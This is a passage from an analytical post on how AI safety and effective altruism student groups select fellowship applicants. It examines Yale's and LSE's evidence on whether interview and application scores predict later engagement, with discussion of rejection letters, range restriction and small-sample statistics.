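Organizers who favour selection can reply that groups lose people by rejecting them badly. Yale's group sent a personal email with its guarantee of a place in a later cohort, telling the applicant that they were wanted. Several people had taken up such offers in earlier rounds, and the organizers thought the wait helped show who was committed. They could also give places to applicants with a strong reason to join immediately, because one or two of those accepted usually dropped out before the start. At the University of California, Irvine, AI Safety UCI will consider students for membership if they have read about half the syllabus on their own or finished a course from BlueDot, a provider of AI safety courses.

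A 2026 review of rejection letters from more than 20 AI safety programmes found that the letters could be much better. The reviewer, who had received many rejections, collected letters from colleagues and programmes and used Anthropic's Claude to look for patterns. Many programmes sent every rejected applicant the same letter, however close they had come to being accepted. Nearly every letter told people to apply again, which is poor advice for someone who applied to the wrong kind of programme. Almost half recommended BlueDot, which can frustrate people who have already taken its courses.

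A few programmes handled rejections much better. ML4Good had seven versions of its rejection letter, including one that encouraged overqualified applicants to apply as teachers. Horizon's career accelerator invited its strongest rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington and paid their expenses. The reviewer recommended at least two letters, one for people who had narrowly missed out and one for people who needed much more preparation.

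The review compares what programmes wrote and has no data on what the recipients did next. Most of the programmes also come at a later stage than an intro fellowship. The reviewer ranked suggestions for rejected applicants, and joining a local university group is at the lowest level, among the things anyone can start this week. A research programme can refer people to a lower level, but a university group that turns someone away from its first course can suggest little except an online course or reading alone, unless its other events are open. The reviewer's own letters invite everyone to monthly meetups and online lectures, and a student group could easily do the same.

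### Open entry first, selection afterwards

Staged selection lets organizers meet people before deciding whom to select. A commenter on *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* praised the group for doing broad introductory outreach and selecting for later activities. This approach also fits the support for selective membership in the 2024 poll, but not the support for selective intro fellowships.

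Open groups need a lot of places, but groups have found ways to provide them. *College students* (Bluhm, 2026) reports that Princeton's EA group had more than 130 sign-ups for an online summer fellowship for incoming first-years, with ten facilitators running 14 sections. Fewer may have finished, since online courses are easy to abandon. Harvard, Brown and MIT were trying the same model. During term, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) does all the reading in its weekly meetings, which makes the programme easier for busy students.

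The fullest figures on staged selection come from Georgia Tech's AI safety group in 2024–25, the year before it began turning away most autumn applicants. Yixiong and Parv reported more than 160 applications and 16 sections of six to eight students, or 96 to 128 places, so the course could not have taken everyone. After six weeks, participants could apply to the group's research programmes, and each semester the organizers invited promising graduates of the course to help run the group. More than 30 students responded when the organizers advertised research places in April 2025, and the group had six projects under way that summer.

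The organizers estimated that over 90% of their current organizers and engaged members had been through the fellowship, but that under 20% of participants became engaged members. Yixiong and Parv called this "high recall and low precision", meaning that the fellowship included nearly everyone who became active in the group, along with many people who did not.

The 90% figure does not show that the course led anyone to become active. If a course is the normal way into a club, most active members will have taken it, whether it inspired them or they arrived already convinced. A very selective club could report the same percentage. The figure also leaves out the applicants who never got a place, some of whom might have become the club's best members.

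Some participants outside the 20% may have gone on to work on AI safety elsewhere, and others may have learned something useful and returned to their degrees, so their places were not necessarily wasted. The course also took a modest amount of time to run. Sixteen sections meeting for 90 minutes a week over six weeks come to 144 hours of discussion. If fewer than 26 people became engaged, that is at least five and a half hours for each of them, not counting preparation. Organizers who think that is too much could run fewer sections, but they would have to decide whom to leave out. If they halved the number of places and filled them by lottery, they could expect to lose about half of their future engaged members. Choosing by application form would do better only if the forms helped predict who would stay.

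## Whether applications predict who stays and contributes

Two EA groups, at Yale and the London School of Economics (LSE), have checked whether their application scores predicted what participants did later. Both had small cohorts, and their own organizers did the analysis.

### Yale's scores

In summer 2020, Yale's organizers scored applicants on seven criteria: altruism, open-mindedness, enthusiasm, the drive to do as much good as possible, willingness to act on EA ideas, inexperience with EA (marked only from 1 to 3) and fit with a discussion group (judged only in the interview). To test open-mindedness, they asked applicants to pick something they believed and argue both sides of it. *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective* credits the idea of separate ratings to the interviewing advice in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Interviewers entered their marks before starting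 the next interview.

McCurdy and Woodside began to doubt the scores when a couple of people who had barely got in became extremely involved. They ranked the participants in each of four cohorts by engagement. Those who became president of the group ranked highest, followed by those who joined its executive team. Ordinary board members, regular attendees and mentors came next, on the same level, above people who had led a section or taken the advanced course. Those who dropped out and never came back ranked lowest.

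They then compared this ranking with the ranking by total interview score, using Spearman's rank correlation. This correlation is 1 when two rankings match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Cohort | People interviewed | Rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
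| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

None of the four correlations differs significantly from zero. With about 15 participants per cohort, the intervals are so wide that each includes both a strong positive correlation and a fairly strong negative one.

McCurdy and Woodside reasoned that if the scores did not predict how the people they admitted would do, they had no evidence that the last person admitted was a better choice than the first person rejected. They agreed that the scoring might still be good. But interviews took a lot of time and left room for unconscious bias, and after two years without seeing a benefit, they thought it was reasonable to stop doing them.

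One commenter thought the data did not support even that conclusion, because a strong positive relationship might well exist but, by chance, not have shown up in the four cohorts. The commenter suggested estimating how likely the scores were to be useful enough to justify the effort, since people often make sensible decisions on evidence that is not statistically significant. Yale's answer was, in effect, that a laborious procedure must be shown to be worth the effort. That is a reasonable rule for a group with room for everyone. A group that has to turn people away must choose somehow, but it could do so by lottery with almost no effort.

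Another commenter noticed that the scores were not based only on expected engagement. Applicants already keen on EA lost marks for experience but were also likely to become very involved, which would lower the correlation. The commenter doubted that this mattered much, because experience was only one of seven criteria.

### The missing low scorers

The most serious objection came from David Moss, who asked whether Yale had a problem of range restriction, in which a correlation weakens because researchers can observe only people with high scores. Another commenter gave the example of professional basketball. Teams are right to pick tall players, but height has little to do with how much those players earn, because nearly everyone short enough to be at a disadvantage has already been screened out.

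Suppose that interview scores and later engagement have a correlation of 0.40 among everyone interviewed, that both follow a normal distribution, and that the group admits the top 40% by score. The standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread, is then only 0.56 times as large among those admitted as among everyone interviewed. If *r* is the original correlation and *u* is this ratio, the correlation among those admitted is

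*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²) = (0.40 × 0.56) / √(1 − 0.16 + 0.16 × 0.31) ≈ 0.24.

In a cohort of 15, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A group with a cohort this small would miss a real and useful relationship nearly nine times out of ten.

Yale's organizers replied that they had rejected few people in some cohorts. In each spring round they interviewed 22 and admitted around 15, so most of the range remained. But under the same assumptions, admitting 15 out of 22 still reduces a correlation of 0.40 to about 0.29, far below 0.51. Even with the spring cohorts included, four nonsignificant results in a row would happen about half the time.

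A rough calculation combining the four cohorts, with more weight on those with narrower intervals, gives a correlation of about −0.04, with a 95% interval from about −0.36 to 0.30. If the true correlation among everyone interviewed were 0.40, cohorts filtered like Yale's should average about 0.27, close to the top of that interval. So the scores probably did not predict engagement strongly, though a correlation of 0.2 among all interviewees would fit the results reasonably well.

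The way Yale made its final choices could also have hidden a relationship. The organizers used the scores only as a guide, so applicants admitted with mediocre scores had presumably impressed somebody in a way that the scores did not capture. These low scorers would then be unusually promising, and the correlation within the cohort could be zero or negative even if the scores were informative across all applicants.

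A commenter suggested measuring engagement among the rejected applicants too. Moss pointed out that this would create the opposite error. If the programme makes people more engaged and admits only high scorers, the scores will appear to predict engagement even if they have no predictive value.

The interviewees had also selected themselves by filling in a form, doing some reading and turning up at an agreed time. In a reply, Woodside, who posts as ThomasW, accepted that the scores might have been more useful if Yale had interviewed anyone who left an email address. The finding therefore applies best to groups that already ask this much of applicants.

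Yale had a chance to avoid most of these problems in autumn 2020, when it admitted everyone it interviewed. The organizers said they could later analyze that cohort, once they knew how engaged its members had become. They do not appear to have published that analysis, or any results from the checkbox scoring system and survey of former participants that they planned at the same time.

Yale later reported how many people stayed involved from two 2021 cohorts, but not their scores. Four of the 17 people who completed the spring programme stayed involved, as did six of the 15 who began a summer programme. Eleven of those 15 were about to start their first year, and five of the 11 stayed, compared with one of the other four. These numbers are tiny, but a student's year may predict involvement at least as well as Yale's scores, and groups can learn it without an interview. New students have few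 other commitments and several years left to take part.

### LSE's group interviews

LSE's organizers repeated the exercise after their first intro fellowship. They had received more applications than they could handle and rejected about 60% of applicants. They had no time for individual interviews, so they put applicants in online rooms in groups of four to six, with a facilitator who mostly listened. The applicants discussed an article, estimated the number of piano tuners in London, and debated whether to remove 100 tonnes of carbon from the atmosphere or save a child from malaria. Sessions lasted up to 75 minutes, so each applicant took about 15 minutes of a facilitator's time, half the length of the shortest interviews at Yale.

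These interviews predicted how well people did in the programme's discussions. Applicants who scored one standard deviation higher in the interview later scored about 0.74 standard deviations higher for discussion. The organizer who ran the analysis thought this was because the interview was so much like the programme. Some facilitators probably also scored both the interviews and the discussions, so a good first impression could have raised both scores.

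The written application was much less useful. Readers had scored it for altruism, academic and career prospects, open-mindedness, commitment and prior understanding of EA. Only prior understanding helped predict overall performance, and none of the five predicted the quality of discussion. The organizer recommended giving the interview nearly all the weight and using the application only to catch very unusual answers.

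Applicants' total scores did not predict how much they engaged with the group, which matches Yale's result. When the organizer separated the two parts, higher interview scores correlated with more engagement and higher written scores with less. Applicants who seemed more committed or more open-minded in their written applications engaged less. Perhaps committed participants did the optional reading instead of going to socials. A commenter wondered whether the form had instead measured willingness to go along with social pressure. The organizer thought the small sample was the most likely explanation.

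The small sample also makes the most impressive figure in the analysis unreliable. The total score explained about 35% of the variation in participants' overall performance. When the organizer let the computer choose the best weight for the interview and for each written criterion, the share rose to 69%. But adding predictors never lowers this share, even if they are random numbers, because the computer can use them to fit chance patterns in the data. With 15 participants, replacing one predictor with six would be expected to raise the share from 35% to about 60% by chance alone. With ten participants, it would reach about 76%. The sample was probably smaller than 20, because a score that explained 35% of the variation among 20 people would normally be significant at the 1% level, and LSE's was significant only at the 10% level. The new weights would have to predict performance in another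 cohort before anyone could trust them.

LSE also compared all its applicants, including those it had rejected. Those admitted were 35% more likely to engage with the group, but this difference disappeared once the organizer controlled for application scores. This may mean that the fellowship did not increase engagement and that the people admitted were keener to begin with. If so, the scores had some predictive value across the whole pool, even though total scores had none among those admitted, a pattern that range restriction produces.

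However, LSE had used the scores to decide whom to admit. Few people with similar scores got different decisions, so the analysis was unlikely to separate the programme's effect from that of the scores. It also covered only the weeks when the programme was running, whereas Yale's ranking included what people did afterwards, such as joining the board.

### Evidence from a more advanced programme

MATS, the AI safety research programme, has far more applicants than any student group, but they differ from applicants to an intro fellowship. MATS applicants first complete a general form that takes one to two hours. Those who advance go through further checks, which can include references, coding tests, trial tasks and interviews. In an earlier round, MATS judged people mainly on prior research experience and their answers to mentors' questions. Most applicants to an intro fellowship have no research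 record to assess, and the fellowship is supposed to help them find out whether the subject interests them.

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Someone from the programme reported that measures of participants' technical ability had risen consistently, including mentors' ratings, later jobs and scores on a coding test. This is weak evidence that its selection works, because a programme that admits people partly on coding tests will see those scores rise as it becomes more selective, whether or not they predict good research. Better applicants or better training could explain the other improvements.

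A website dated May 2026 presents what appear to be analyses of MATS's internal admissions data. It lists no author or publisher, so its figures aren't reliable enough to use until MATS or someone else vouches for them.

### When a filter is worth using

Even an accurate filter has little value to a group that can take everyone. If ten of 40 applicants would become active members if admitted, a group that fills 16 places by lottery can expect to admit four of them. Choosing by a score that has a correlation of 0.40 with engagement raises that to about six, while a correlation of 0.10 raises it to between four and five. A group with 40 places can admit all ten, and would lose about four of them if it used the better score to choose only 16 people.

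Filtering applicants also takes time. A group that held a lottery and spent the interview hours on another section of eight would have 24 places and could expect to admit six of the ten future members, as many as the group that used the better score. Interviews make more sense when something other than organizers' time is scarce, such as rooms or good facilitators, or when they take as little time as LSE's.

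Many groups come closer to having room for every applicant than Yale did in the summer it received 80 applications. Joris P reported that groups in CEA's pilot scheme averaged 32 applications, enough to fill only four sections of eight. When a group has places for nearly all its applicants, it rejects so few that even a good score can add little. In the example above, with 34 places, selecting by the better score would admit about one more future member than a lottery.

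This calculation treats every active member as equally valuable. One commenter on Yale's analysis suggested groups should also ask how good it would be if a particular applicant became really involved. McCurdy and Woodside replied that this might be worth considering, since they were bad at predicting who would get involved anyway. But they doubted they would be much better at judging an applicant's potential, and did not know when they would find out whether their judgments were right.

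### Engagement is a poor measure of impact

Yale's organizers measured engagement because they could observe it, and because many of the group's most engaged members had gone into careers the organizers considered high-impact and had credited the group. End-of-programme surveys were harder to interpret. A participant might say the programme had greatly affected their career plans, but the organizers did not know whether the effect would last.

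But the ranking Yale used for its earlier cohorts rewarded people who liked running student groups. A participant who disliked the social atmosphere, or spent all their spare time on a useful project elsewhere, would finish near the bottom. So would somebody who remembered the arguments five years later and changed jobs. Final-year students had little time to climb the ranking before they left. After the summer 2021 programme, one participant did a trial in AI alignment theory with the researcher Evan Hubinger, and another went to work at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre. Neither achievement would have raised a participant's place in the earlier ranking.

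Hiring data suggest that engagement with EA is only loosely related to what employers in the movement want. In *Does participation in Effective Altruism predict success when applying to CEA?*, AK. and West (2022) looked at 492 applicants for eight jobs. Applicants who said they had attended EA Global or read a book about EA were somewhat more likely to advance, but the relationship was so noisy that AK. and West advised hiring managers against filtering strongly on engagement. Progress in a hiring round is also only a rough sign of how much good someone will do, and people already involved in EA may have known better what CEA was looking for.

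Student groups could track careers instead, but this takes a long time. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* used LinkedIn to compare the roles people held when they applied for advice with their roles 7.5 to 13 months later. The researchers thought this was probably too soon for most people to have acted on a change of plan. Student groups would have to wait even longer, because a first-year who joins an intro fellowship may not look for a full-time job for another three years.
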